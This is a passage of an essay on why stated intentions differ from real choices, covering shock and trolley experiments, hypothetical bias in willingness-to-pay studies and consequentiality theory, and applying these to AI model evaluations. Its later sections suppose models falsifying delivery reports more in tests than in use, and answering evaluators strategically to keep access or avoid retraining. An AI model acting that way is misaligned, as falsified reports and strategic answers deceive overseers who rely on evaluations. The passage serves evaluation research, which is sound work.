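This £11 gap may not come entirely from the money being real. Readers of the description had to say whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The published average and spread match what we would see if two of the 26 readers kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing (2 × £20 ÷ 26 = £1.54). People in the real version could compromise 20 times, paying 40p to soften a shock without preventing it. Some readers might also have compromised if they had been given that option.

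### Details that the description omits or makes salient

FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three fuller versions in which the money and the shocks were still imaginary. The first was a longer text. In the second, people worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the third, they also met the stranger and felt the sample shock, as in the real experiment. People kept more money with each step, and in the third version the amount they kept was statistically indistinguishable from the amount kept in the real experiment.

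This result counts against the view that hypothetical answers are wrong simply because nothing is at stake, since nothing was at stake in the fullest version either, and people still chose much as they did with real money. It is also encouraging for AI evaluators who build simulated workplaces instead of describing them in a paragraph. But only 15 people took part in that version, so the study could have missed a true difference of about £3 in either direction. The match could also be partly a coincidence, because keeping imaginary money in exchange for imaginary shocks hurts nobody, and some participants may have treated the task as a game.

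A description can also mislead through what it includes, because respondents focus on the event described and overlook what else will be happening. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2000) asked college football fans how happy they would be in the days after their team won. Fans who had first written down what else they would be doing on those days made less extreme predictions.

Making a scenario more realistic doesn't always bring people's answers closer to the ones they give in a real situation. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) asked whether a person should press a button that shifts a loss from several people to one. In an imagined case about a train, the person's role in the scene shifted answers in one direction. In an imagined game show, a much more familiar setting, it shifted them in the opposite direction. When the researchers staged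 the game show for real, the shift was in the same direction as in the train case. Participants were judging what someone ought to do, not predicting conduct, but a researcher relying on the more realistic story would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

### One mouse or five

The train case is a version of the trolley problem, probably the best-known invented situation in moral psychology. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a real version at Ghent University. Each of 192 students stood before two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The students were told that after 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless they pressed a button to redirect it to the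 single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students read a description and said whether they would press the button.

Of the students who read the description, 34% said they would let the five mice take the shock, while 16% of those who faced the cages did so. All the students had also rated ten written dilemmas. These ratings predicted the readers' answers about the mice but had no detectable link with the choices students made in the laboratory. The ratings did predict how fast students pressed the button and how much doubt and discomfort they reported.

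Of the four published commentaries on the study, *Comparing the effects of hypothetical moral preferences on real-life and hypothetical behavior* (Evans and Brandt, 2019) made the most damaging point. Detecting a link in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two links differ, and when Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this in their reply and added that the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. A stronger preference for saving the greater number multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 among readers and by 1.35 among students at the cages, but the margin of error around 1.35 runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes 2.14.

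Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, doubted that the students believed the shocks were real. On average, the students were 55% sure that no shock would come, although only 12 were certain. A student who half expects nothing to happen can press the button with less concern, so disbelief might produce the same result as a real change of mind. Bostyn and Roets replied that the results did not depend on how skeptical the students were and stayed the same when the most skeptical were excluded.

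In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) combined each student's ratings of acting and of not acting into a single score, and found a borderline link between that score and the student's real choice. Bostyn and Roets consider the score statistically unsound. Plunkett and Greene's broader objection is that researchers use trolley dilemmas to learn how changing a situation changes people's judgments, not to predict which individuals will act. On this view, the dilemmas can measure those effects well even if they don't predict anyone's conduct.

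Researchers also dispute what the choices mean. Psychologists usually interpret pressing the button as concern for total harm, and refusing as obedience to a rule against causing harm. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) object in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that nobody has tested this interpretation, and that people may press or refuse for other reasons or even at random.

Later evidence supports several of the critics. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people chose whether two human volunteers or a third would receive a painful shock, and this time the shocks were real. According to the paper's abstract, answers to written dilemmas predicted these choices moderately. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Some participants gave reasons that fit neither standard category, for example that two people in pain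 at least have each other. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026), 301 people decided which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. Their answers to trolley problems four to five years earlier predicted these choices.

About a third of the people in the shock experiment reversed their decision when they faced the same choice again, mostly to spread the pain evenly. Bostyn reports that knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second. This limits what any questionnaire can achieve, because a written answer can hardly predict a real choice better than an earlier real choice does.

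### Mistaken theories of oneself

In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked people to predict their own good deeds and other people's, then measured what people did. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) summarises the results.

| Act | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
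| Cooperate in a game that rewards betrayal | 84% | 64% | 61% |

People predicted others' behavior fairly accurately but expected to behave differently themselves. Their self-predictions were also not much better than strangers' predictions at identifying which individuals would act. In one study of voting, people's predictions about themselves correlated at 0.51 with what they did, compared with 0.48 for predictions by strangers who had read five facts about them.

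Dunning argues that people mispredict their own conduct because they think circumstances govern other people's behavior while their own follows from their intentions. The clearest example is an experiment on helping, in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces in front of either one person or a group of three. Students said they would be about 90% likely to help in both cases, but expected the share of others who helped to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. In the real situation, it fell from 50% to 23%. The students' predictions about themselves missed the group's effect completely, while their predictions about others came close to its size (22 points against 27), even though both predicted rates were too high.

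People could produce the same figures by saying they would always help in order to look good. Exam predictions are better evidence of sincere error, because the researcher will soon see the actual result, so students have little reason to inflate their forecasts. Students still gave too much weight to their target score when predicting their own results, but relied on past grades when predicting someone else's.

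Dunning recommends asking people what others would do. This often works, but it depends on people understanding how others behave. FeldmanHall and colleagues described their shock experiment to 88 people and asked whether participants would inflict more or less harm when the situation was real. Of these, 74% expected less harm, but participants actually inflicted more. Researchers have since put such indirect questions to language models as well.

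The size of the error also varies between cultures. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from Britain and other individualist countries gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted a week earlier. Children from Spain and other more collectivist countries gave, on average, exactly what they had predicted.

### Which way does each error run?

| Cause | Direction of the error | Known in advance? |
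|---|---|---|
| Wanting to look good | Toward whatever the audience approves of | Usually, if the researcher knows the audience |
| Absent costs | Toward acts that take money or effort in reality | Usually |
| Absent feelings | Either way: people overestimate indignation and may underestimate temptation | Seldom |
| Omitted or salient details | Either way, depending on the detail | No |
| Mistaken theories of oneself | Toward good intentions, and toward denying that the situation matters | Usually, but the size depends on culture |

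Which answer makes a person look good depends on the audience. Most of LaPiere's hotel keepers said they would not accept Chinese guests, although they had already done so. Anti-Chinese feeling was strong in the country at the time, so some of them may have thought that "no" was the respectable answer.

A researcher who knows which way people's predictions err can treat their answers as an upper or lower limit, and with enough past cases can correct them. In Epley and Dunning's three studies, the share of people who acted was between 52% and 73% of the share who said they would. If 80% of a similar group say they will do some other good deed, a reasonable forecast is that between 41% and 58% will do it. Economists apply the same kind of correction when people overstate how much they would pay for something.

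No such correction exists for trolley-type choices. In the mouse experiment, 66% said they would press the button and 84% did. Colman and colleagues also describe their own earlier experiment, in which participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage lost a meal instead of five children. Among British participants, 91% said they would click and 80% did, while among Chinese participants 73% said they would and 49% did. If 75% of respondents say they would sacrifice one to spare five, a researcher can't tell from these results whether the share who would actually do it is higher or lower.

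## How much do people overstate what they would pay, and what corrects it?

Stated and actual payments are both sums of money, so economists can express the gap between them as a ratio. They call this gap hypothetical bias, which is the systematic difference between answers that have no consequences and choices that people carry out. In most studies people overstate what they would pay, usually by a modest amount, though a few studies have found enormous overstatements.

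Suppose a conservation group asks 100 people how much they would give to restore a wetland, and the average answer is $12. It then asks another 100 people, chosen in the same way, for an actual donation and collects an average of $8. With these invented figures, the calculation is:

hypothetical payment ÷ actual payment = 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5

People said they would donate 50% more than they actually gave.

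### What the meta-analyses found

List and Gallet (2001) pooled 29 experiments in a meta-analysis and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. The bias was larger for public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they pay, than for private ones. It was also larger when people said how much they would accept to give something up than when they said how much they would pay to get it. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) reran this analysis in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. They still found a larger bias for public goods, but the result on giving things up depended on two extreme values from a single study, which had used different methods for imaginary and real money.

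For their own meta-analysis, Murphy and colleagues kept only studies that used the same method for both amounts and reported both in money. This left 28 studies with 83 ratios. The mean ratio was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35, so in half of the comparisons people overstated by 35% or less. The two figures differ because ten ratios were very large. Those ten averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54:

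(10 × 10.3 + 73 × 1.54) ÷ 83 ≈ 2.60

The median therefore describes an ordinary study better than the mean does. But Murphy and colleagues found no pattern in the extreme cases, so a researcher can't tell in advance whether a new survey will be ordinary. They warned against dismissing these cases as outliers, but some researchers remove outliers arbitrarily, according to *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies.

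The stated amount was the best predictor of a large bias. In the simplest equation that Murphy and colleagues fitted, a stated average of $7.18 corresponds to an actual payment of $3.89 (a ratio of 1.84), and a stated average of $26.55 to one of $10.24 (a ratio of 2.59). The sizes are less certain than the direction, because the paper also puts the ratio for a stated $10 at about 1, whereas the published equation gives about 2. Part of the pattern may also be arithmetic. The ratio is the stated amount divided by the actual payment, so a study whose respondents exaggerated wildly will have both a large stated amount and a large ratio, even if people exaggerate no more about expensive goods than about cheap ones.

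Respondents overstated what they would pay by less when they chose between options, or accepted or refused a price, than when they had to name a sum. Students overstated by more, but the student studies were all laboratory experiments, so Murphy and colleagues couldn't tell whether the people or the setting caused the difference.

*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) gathered a much larger set of studies, 131 in total. People said they would spend about twice as much as they actually did, as Crane (2018) reports for Ohio State University in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*. Students were no less reliable than anyone else. The bias was smaller in choice experiments, which are conjoint experiments in which people choose between options. Contrary to a common belief, auctions offered little improvement over asking people to vote on a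 proposal at a stated cost. Hu thinks even a factor of two may be too low, because most of the "actual" payments were made in staged settings, such as a classroom arranged to look like a shop, where people may know that someone is watching.

People seem to overstate less for consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies with more than 24,000 observations. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, report the overstatement in that analysis as a factor of 1.2, the lowest of the meta-analyses they compare. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that people overstated more with indirect methods, such as choice experiments, than with direct questions, which contradicts both Murphy and colleagues and Penn and Hu.

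| Meta-analysis | Studies | Hypothetical ÷ actual payment |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | Mean about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | About 2 on average |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 (consumer goods) | About 1.2 |

### When paid and unpaid answers agree

Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choice experiments with more realistic ones. Slightly more than half found clear bias, and the rest found little or had mixed results. Bias was often negligible in health studies, but common and substantial in studies of consumer goods and transport.

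Whether studies found bias depended as much on what they measured as on the subject. Many found bias in the total amount people would pay, or in the share who would buy at all, but not in how people traded one feature against another. Suppose shoppers say they would pay $6 for free-range eggs and $4 for ordinary ones, but in the shop they pay $4.50 and $2.50. Both stated prices are $1.50 too high, yet the premium for free-range eggs is $2 either way. The best survey format in the Swiss citizenship study also got the effects roughly right and the rate wrong. In Whitehead and colleagues' study of beach visits, as described by Haghani and colleagues, the survey gave inaccurate estimates of how many trips people would take but reliable estimates of how demand responded to cost.

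Real and hypothetical amounts sometimes agree. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter compared real and imaginary payments for a donation to a wildlife campaign and for a voucher, and found significant bias only for the donation. They suggest that people enjoy thinking well of themselves, and that an imaginary donation gives them that pleasure for free. A real donation gives them some of it too, so they doubt that even real payments for a moral cause measure only what the cause is worth to people. Choosing between a smaller sum now and a larger one later doesn't make people look generous, and Haghani and colleagues report that people discount future money about equally whether it is real or imaginary.

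Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, collected 86 comparisons from 21 studies of what people would accept to give something up. Most showed no hypothetical bias, or less than is usual for questions about paying. Many economists had long avoided asking questions about what people would accept because they feared exaggerated answers, but a single study seems to have created the impression of extreme bias. In Penn and Hu's own field experiment, the amounts people would accept for a container of honey did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical offers.

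Findings that stated and actual payments match need a close look, because a study can miss a difference that exists. In 1987, Dickie and colleagues found that what people said they would pay for pints of strawberries was consistent with what others paid. Harrison and Rutström later re-examined the data and argued that the results were mixed, with hypothetical values 58% higher on average. The match is clearest for ordinary private goods with no moral side, which fits the idea that people overstate partly to look good. But people also know more about honey and strawberries than about wildlife campaigns, and familiarity could explain some of the difference in overstatement.

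### The dispute over contingent valuation

The size of the bias became a legal question in 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska and lawyers had to put a price on the damage. Many people who would never visit the coast still cared about it. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, uses the term passive use value for what a person would give up to protect a place that perhaps nobody will visit. Market prices generally don't reveal such values, so economists ask about them in surveys, a method called contingent valuation.

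The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel that included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could rely on surveys of what people say they would pay. In 1993 the panel concluded that carefully designed surveys could provide a starting point for assessing damages.

Hausman (2012), in another article titled *Contingent Valuation*, came to the opposite view after nearly two more decades of research. He had once considered the method dubious and now thought it hopeless. The OECD summarises his critique as three lasting problems. Answers show hypothetical bias, people demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and stated amounts barely change with the quantity of the good (insensitivity to scope). Hausman considers the last problem among the hardest to solve, and believes that respondents often have no stable preference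 and invent their answers "on the fly". He would give the surveys no weight in public decisions and leave the valuation to appointed experts or to Congress.

In the same issue of the journal, Carson defended surveys as a practical alternative where no prices exist. Under Hausman's remedy, experts who decide how much to spend on restoring a coast are still putting a value on it. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answered Hausman's objections in *From Hopeless to Curious?* but argued that the debate was still open.

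The objection that people's answers barely change with the scope of the benefit is more serious than the objection that they exaggerate, because scaling the answers down doesn't fix it. Suppose people say they would pay $30 to clean one lake and $32 to clean ten. Halving both answers gives $15 and $16, which may be closer to what people would actually pay, but still doesn't show how much they value cleaning nine more lakes. Even if stated and actual payments for one lake matched exactly, a researcher wouldn't know whether the amount depended on how many lakes were cleaned. A scenario evaluation of an AI model could fail in the same way, for example if the model gave the same answers whether a false report concealed one late delivery or a thousand.

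### How economists test a correction

In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues examined 56 tests of ways to reduce hypothetical bias. About half compared the corrected answers with a more realistic benchmark, usually one involving real payments. The rest only checked whether the correction lowered the stated amounts, on the assumption that lower meant more accurate. Without a benchmark, unchanged amounts could mean that the correction failed or that there was no bias to remove, and reduced amounts could have fallen too far.

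A better test needs at least three groups. In *Hypothetical Bias*, Champ, Moore and Bishop asked one group for actual donations and two groups about hypothetical ones. One of the hypothetical groups got a follow-up question about how certain they were, and the other got a warning about the bias. Comparing each of these groups with the first shows how close each correction brings hypothetical donations to actual ones.

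Murphy and colleagues found nine studies that reported results both with and without a correction. Correction lowered the median ratio of stated to actual payment from 2.66 to 1.18. But the uncorrected ratio in these studies was about twice the median for the whole collection (1.35). Researchers may tend to try corrections where they expect a large bias, so the same methods would probably achieve less in an ordinary survey.

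### Cheap talk

The most common correction is a script that economists call cheap talk. Before asking the questions, the researcher tells respondents that people often say they would pay more than they actually do, explains why this might happen, and asks them to answer as if the payment were real. Cummings and Taylor introduced it in 1999.

Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis, cheap talk reduced the gap between hypothetical and actual payments by 41%. In the wetland example, where people actually give $8, this would lower the average answer from $12 to $10.36. Haghani and colleagues' review includes studies in which cheap talk helped mainly respondents unfamiliar with the product, or only those who found the task easy. In one study, it reduced the bias but also made people's choices less consistent with each other.

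The effect of cheap talk can also wear off. Howard, Roe and Nisbet (2019), in *Hypothetical Bias Mitigation in Choice Experiments*, asked Ohio residents to choose between policies for reducing pollution and harmful algae in Lake Erie. Cheap talk made them more sensitive to price at first, but the effect faded as they made more choices. Honesty priming, in which respondents do a word task containing terms such as "honest" and "sincere", had no effect online. One remedy for fading is to remind respondents before every choice that they can decline all the options. Alemu and Olsen tested this with novel foods and found that it removed or reduced the bias for various product features.

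Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that cheap talk works better for public goods and where the actual bias is larger. They suggest that some studies found no benefit because there was little bias to remove. In some of the studies where cheap talk seemed to work, respondents may have lowered their answers to oblige the researcher, without thinking any harder about what they would pay, because they learned from the script which way their answers were expected to be wrong. Without real payments for comparison, researchers can't distinguish obliging answers from more careful ones.

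### Recoding uncertain answers

Another method keeps the same question but changes how researchers count the answers. After respondents say yes to a payment, they rate how sure they are, often on a scale from 0 to 10. The researcher then counts every "yes" below a chosen cutoff as a "no". In 1997, Champ and colleagues found that hypothetical donations far exceeded real ones, but the difference disappeared when they counted only the yeses of respondents who were very certain.

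In Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis, follow-up questions about certainty reduced the gap between what people said they would pay and what they actually paid by 99%. The gap was 95% smaller in surveys that stressed the importance of honest answers. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, confirmed that recoding answers based on certainty reduces the gap more than cheap talk does. They also found strong evidence that recoding can overcorrect.

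Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they would give $20 to a charity, and 60% say yes. When the charity asks a similar group for the money, 40% pay.

| Certainty of the "yes" | People | Share counted as donors if the cutoff is here |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 18% |
| 9 | 10 | 28% |
| 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 7 | 8 | 48% |
| 6 or lower | 12 | 60% |

A cutoff of 8 gives exactly the right answer. A cutoff of 10, the strictest rule, predicts 18% and misses more than half of the donors. Now suppose a second charity gets the same survey answers, but 55% of people pay. The uncorrected survey would be off by 5 percentage points, while the cutoff of 8 would be off by 15. Loomis (2014) writes that researchers can use certainty scales to reduce stated amounts until they match actual contributions. But researchers need to know the actual contributions to choose the right cutoff.

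Recoding can overcorrect because it treats doubt as refusal. If ten people are each 70% sure that they would pay, and they judge their own chances correctly, about seven of them will pay, but a certainty cutoff of 8 out of 10 counts none of them. Researchers also usually recode an unsure "yes" as a "no" but leave an unsure "no" unchanged. If the original answers were accurate, any recoding makes them less accurate. Letting respondents abstain at least keeps doubt separate from refusal, and evaluators can give a model the same option.

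The certainty ratings may also be unreliable. Bobinac found that they are malleable and can depend on irrelevant information. In Dekker and colleagues' study of flood protection, accounting for uncertainty raised the estimate of what people would pay instead of lowering it. Beck and colleagues compared three ways of using the ratings in choice experiments and concluded that using the wrong one can make the bias worse.

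### Swearing to tell the truth

Some researchers ask respondents to swear on their honor to answer honestly. The idea comes from research showing that people tend to keep their commitments. Jacquemet and colleagues tested the oath in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. People under oath bid more sincerely with imaginary money than others did with real money. In a later study by Stevens and colleagues, the average hypothetical payment under oath was indistinguishable from the average actual payment.

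The oath has weaker results in choice experiments. Haghani and colleagues found four such studies. In three of them, including one on travel and one on solar energy, the oath didn't change what people said they would pay. It lowered the amounts only in a study of insect-based foods. The three null results are hard to interpret because those studies had no real payments for comparison, and their participants may not have been overstating what they would pay.

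Like anonymity, an oath does little to help people who are sincerely wrong about what they would do. But it may do more than discourage lying, since Kemper and colleagues found that an oath changed which thoughts came to mind as people chose, and in what order.

### Dividing by a calibration factor

The simplest correction, which needs no change to the survey, is to divide the stated amount by a ratio from earlier research. NOAA used a factor of two, so a survey average of $40 would become $20.

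No single factor can correct for ratios as varied as those Murphy and colleagues collected, which ran from 0.76 to 25.08. If the true ratio is their median of 1.35, dividing the stated amount by two turns a 35% overstatement into an understatement of about a third (1.35 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.68). If the true ratio is ten, the corrected figure is still five times too high.

The problem remains even when the factor comes from a careful study of one good. Suppose the conservation group applies the factor of 1.5 it measured for the wetland to two other surveys, each with an average answer of $12.

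| Good | Stated | Actual | Stated ÷ 1.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping voucher | $12 | $12 | $8 | The correction creates an error |
| Campaign to save a rare species | $12 | $4 | $8 | Still twice too high |

These figures are also invented, but they follow the contrast Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found between a voucher and a moral cause. The wetland factor reflects wanting to look good, not having to pay and knowing little about the subject. These causes will combine differently for another good, so its factor will differ too.

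Hypothetical answers are sometimes too low. Transport surveys often understate what people will pay to save travel time, so dividing the stated amounts by two would double the factor by which they are wrong. In Tilley and colleagues' study of hygiene programs in Africa, people understated the payment they would need to take part. Giving them extra time to think, another common correction, lowered their answers further below what they later accepted.

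AI evaluators would face the same difficulty with a correction factor. If a model falsified delivery reports half as often in real use as in a test, that would be a reason to halve the test's rate for similar reports, but a poor reason to halve the rate at which the model leaks secrets in a different test.

A safer approach is to measure the factor for the specific good being valued. Fox and colleagues combined a survey with an experimental auction and used the auction results to correct the survey's values. This method works for products that a researcher can sell. It doesn't work for passive use value, such as the value people place on an unspoiled Alaskan coast, because a researcher can't auction the coast. Economists have the fewest alternatives to surveys for this kind of value.

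## Do answers become more truthful when they have consequences, for people and for models?

Carson and the economist Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that survey answers often have consequences, although economists who correct for hypothetical bias usually assume they have none. A government that pays for a survey about an oil-stained coast will probably read the results, so people who care about the coast, or about the tax that would fund its restoration, have a reason to answer carefully. Economists use the term "consequentiality" to mean that respondents believe their answers may affect an outcome they care about. For a single yes-or-no vote, Carson and Groves showed that even a tiny chance of affecting the outcome makes the truthful answer the best one for the respondent.

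### Why a small chance of influence is enough

Suppose a town asks its residents to vote on buying a wood for use as a park, which would cost each of them $10. One resident values the park at v dollars. The town will act on the vote with probability p and ignore it otherwise, and there is a probability q that this resident's vote decides the majority. Compared with a no vote, a yes vote changes what the resident can expect to gain by

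p × q × (v − 10)

Neither p nor q can be negative, so the sign depends only on v. A resident who values the park at $14 should vote yes, and one who values it at $7 should vote no. Cutting p from 100% to 1% makes the stakes a hundred times smaller but doesn't change which vote is better. When p is zero, the expression is zero, so yes and no are equally good for every resident, and economic theory doesn't predict how people will answer.

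A question is incentive-compatible if respondents can't do better than to answer it truthfully. Vossler and Watson, in *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, list four conditions that together make a question incentive-compatible: the respondent cares about the outcome, the authority can make people pay, the question is a yes-or-no vote on one project, and more yes votes make the project more likely. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, add that the vote must not influence any other offer the respondent might get. The vote doesn't have to be binding, and a random sample of residents can stand in for the whole town.

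A survey about donations breaks the rule about other offers. Saying yes costs nothing and may persuade a charity to launch a real appeal, and the respondent can then decline to give. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, conclude that such surveys can be expected to overstate what a cause is worth to people, while actual donations can be expected to understate it, because each donor hopes that others will pay. In the wetland example, where people said they would give $12 and gave $8, the true value might be $10. The survey would then be 20% too high, rather than the 50% found by comparing it with actual donations.

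Adding a third option can also reward an untruthful answer. Suppose a resident likes a large park best, no park second and a small park least. If she thinks the large park has no chance, her best choice is to vote for no park to keep the small one from winning. Many choice experiments offer three or more options.

Carson and Groves therefore think that much of the evidence for hypothetical bias rests on the wrong comparisons. They call experiments with purely hypothetical questions "completely useless" for judging surveys that may count. They are right that a result found when answers have no chance of counting (p = 0) need not hold when they have a 20% chance (p = 0.2). But their theory predicts nothing at p = 0, so it can't explain why people's wrong answers there are so often too high. Giving people a reason to be truthful also doesn't correct the answers of those who are sincerely wrong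 about themselves.

The result for any p above zero also assumes that people care only about outcomes. Suppose a woman gets a good feeling worth $1 from agreeing to a donation, whether or not anyone collects it, and the donation would leave her $6 worse off. If her answer is certain to count, agreeing leaves her $5 worse off, so she refuses. If it has a 10% chance of counting, agreeing leaves her 40 cents better off on average (1 − 0.1 × 6), so she agrees. Her answer changes at a probability of about 17%. Chen and Schonger, in *Social Preferences or Sacred Values*, propose varying the probability that a choice has consequences and using this kind of shift to detect motives based on duty.

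### Votes in the laboratory and at a baseball card show

People may not see that truth is their best answer, even when it is. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, pooled four laboratory studies in which the researchers knew each participant's right vote because they had promised each one a set sum if the proposal passed. Participants voted in line with their own interest in 556 of 603 cases (92.2%). Most mistakes occurred when the sum was close to the cost, though students in Northern Ireland often voted wrongly even with $2 at stake.

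Carson and colleagues tested the theory with a good whose value they did not set. In 2001 they recruited visitors to a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona, and had them vote in groups on whether to buy ticket stubs from the game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played. If more than half of a group voted yes, everyone in it would pay $10 and get a stub. In some groups, a ten-sided die then decided whether the result would count. Other groups voted on a hypothetical purchase. Two other versions deliberately broke the theory's conditions by offering a chance of a free stub.

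| What happened if the vote passed | Yes votes | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone paid and got a stub | 45.8% | 96 |
| 80% chance of paying and getting a stub, otherwise nothing | 41.3% | 46 |
| 50% chance, otherwise nothing | 48.1% | 52 |
| 20% chance, otherwise nothing | 44.0% | 50 |
| Nothing (purely hypothetical) | 60.3% | 58 |
| 80% chance of paying for the stub, 20% chance of a free one | 58.2% | 55 |
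| 20% chance of paying for the stub, 80% chance of a free one | 71.4% | 49 |

Where the vote could count, the share of yes votes showed no trend with the probability. In the hypothetical vote it was about 15 points higher, a difference that chance would seldom produce. The free stubs raised it too, as the theory predicts. With an 80% chance of a free stub, a passed vote is worth

0.2 × (v − 10) + 0.8 × v = v − 2

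so anyone who values a stub at more than $2 should vote yes. With a 20% chance of a free stub the threshold is $8, and with none it is $10. A researcher who read the 71.4% as willingness to pay $10 would be badly wrong, although the voters had answered sensibly.

The votes that could count may differ from one another more than they appear to. With about 50 people in most groups, the estimates are consistent with the share of yes votes rising or falling by up to 16 points as the probability that the vote counts goes from 20% to 100%, a change as large as the gap between the hypothetical vote and the others. A ticket stub is also a mild test, because few people feel a duty to vote for one.

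In an earlier experiment by Cummings and Taylor, groups in Atlanta voted on whether to pay for safety booklets for poor people in New Mexico, and their answers did vary with the probability. Carson and colleagues suggest that those voters may have expected someone else to provide the booklets if they did not. A wish to look or feel generous would explain the result equally well. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014), the published version of the ticket study, derives its predictions without the usual assumption that people weigh outcomes by their probability, and again reports results that fit the theory.

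### A survey before a real referendum

In November 2010, voters in Middleborough, Massachusetts, decided whether to raise property taxes to pay for open space, recreation and water supply protection. Vossler and Watson mailed 2,000 surveys about the proposal before the vote. The proposal's supporters had kept it quiet to avoid opposition, so only 6% of those who replied before the press coverage began knew a vote was coming. The survey also asked respondents how much they expected the town to take the results into account, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (definitely).

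In the referendum, 53.5% voted yes. In the survey, 50.7% of those who later voted said yes. Of the 19% who thought the town would ignore the survey, 25.6% said yes, compared with 57.4% of the others. Vossler and Watson conclude that researchers should set aside the answers of people who think a survey won't count. They found no further difference between those who thought it might count a little and those who were sure it would, which fits the theory's distinction between zero and any positive probability that a survey will count.

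But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random. People who distrust the town may both oppose its taxes and expect it to ignore them, in which case their "no" was truthful. If both groups had voted as they answered, about 51% would have voted yes, which is close to the actual result. Removing the doubters moves the survey's total slightly further from the referendum result, from 2.9 points below it to 3.9 above. It does reduce the average error within the six precincts from 6.0 points to 3.9, but with so few answers per precinct, chance alone would produce errors of several points.

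Vossler and Watson cite two other studies in support. Johnston (2006) compared a survey framed as an advisory vote with a binding referendum, and Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) ran a field experiment in which stated choices might or might not have consequences. Vossler and Watson say such studies typically conclude that the bias disappears among people who think their answers count. The card show study is still cleaner evidence, because the researchers set the probability themselves and rolled the die in front of the voters.

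### What the conditions require of a model

This theory appeals to AI evaluators because a small but credible chance of a real outcome might be enough to get truthful answers. In the formula, p is effectively zero unless the model treats the outcome as something that may really happen. The outcome must also matter to the model's choices, or the value that p multiplies is zero. The model must reliably act to bring the outcome about, but it doesn't need to have feelings.

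Evaluators must also keep their promises, although a model usually can't check whether they do. Visitors to the card show could see the stubs being handed out, whereas a model told that a sponsor will fund a hospital typically keeps no memory of the exchange after answering. If two prompts are identical, the model's answers can't depend on whether the evaluator later sends the money. Keeping a promise can therefore affect answers only through something the model observes during the test or has learned in training. Repeatedly breaking promises could still do harm later, because future models may train on papers that report that the donations were never made.

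The rule about other offers may be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it would relabel late deliveries to reach the 95% target, and adds that the supplier will use the answer to decide whether to let the model edit the spreadsheet. The answer now has consequences, but if access to the spreadsheet matters to the model's choices, its best answer is "no", whatever it would actually do. A model that expects its developer to retrain it because of its answers would be in the same position.

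In three of the four 2026 studies described below, the researchers only told the models about consequences. In the fourth, the models had to do the work they chose.

### Promised outcomes and the quality of writing

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the outcomes a model prefers affect what it does. They first had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people of one nationality or another, or enacting one of two policies. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest on average.

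The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two entries in both orders, without seeing the promises, and chose the better one by majority vote.

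The researchers also varied the prompts in other ways to check whether the quality of the work could change at all. In separate versions, they added a plea for effort, called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", and promised money to a harmful cause.

| Change to the prompt | Comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More preferred instead of less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
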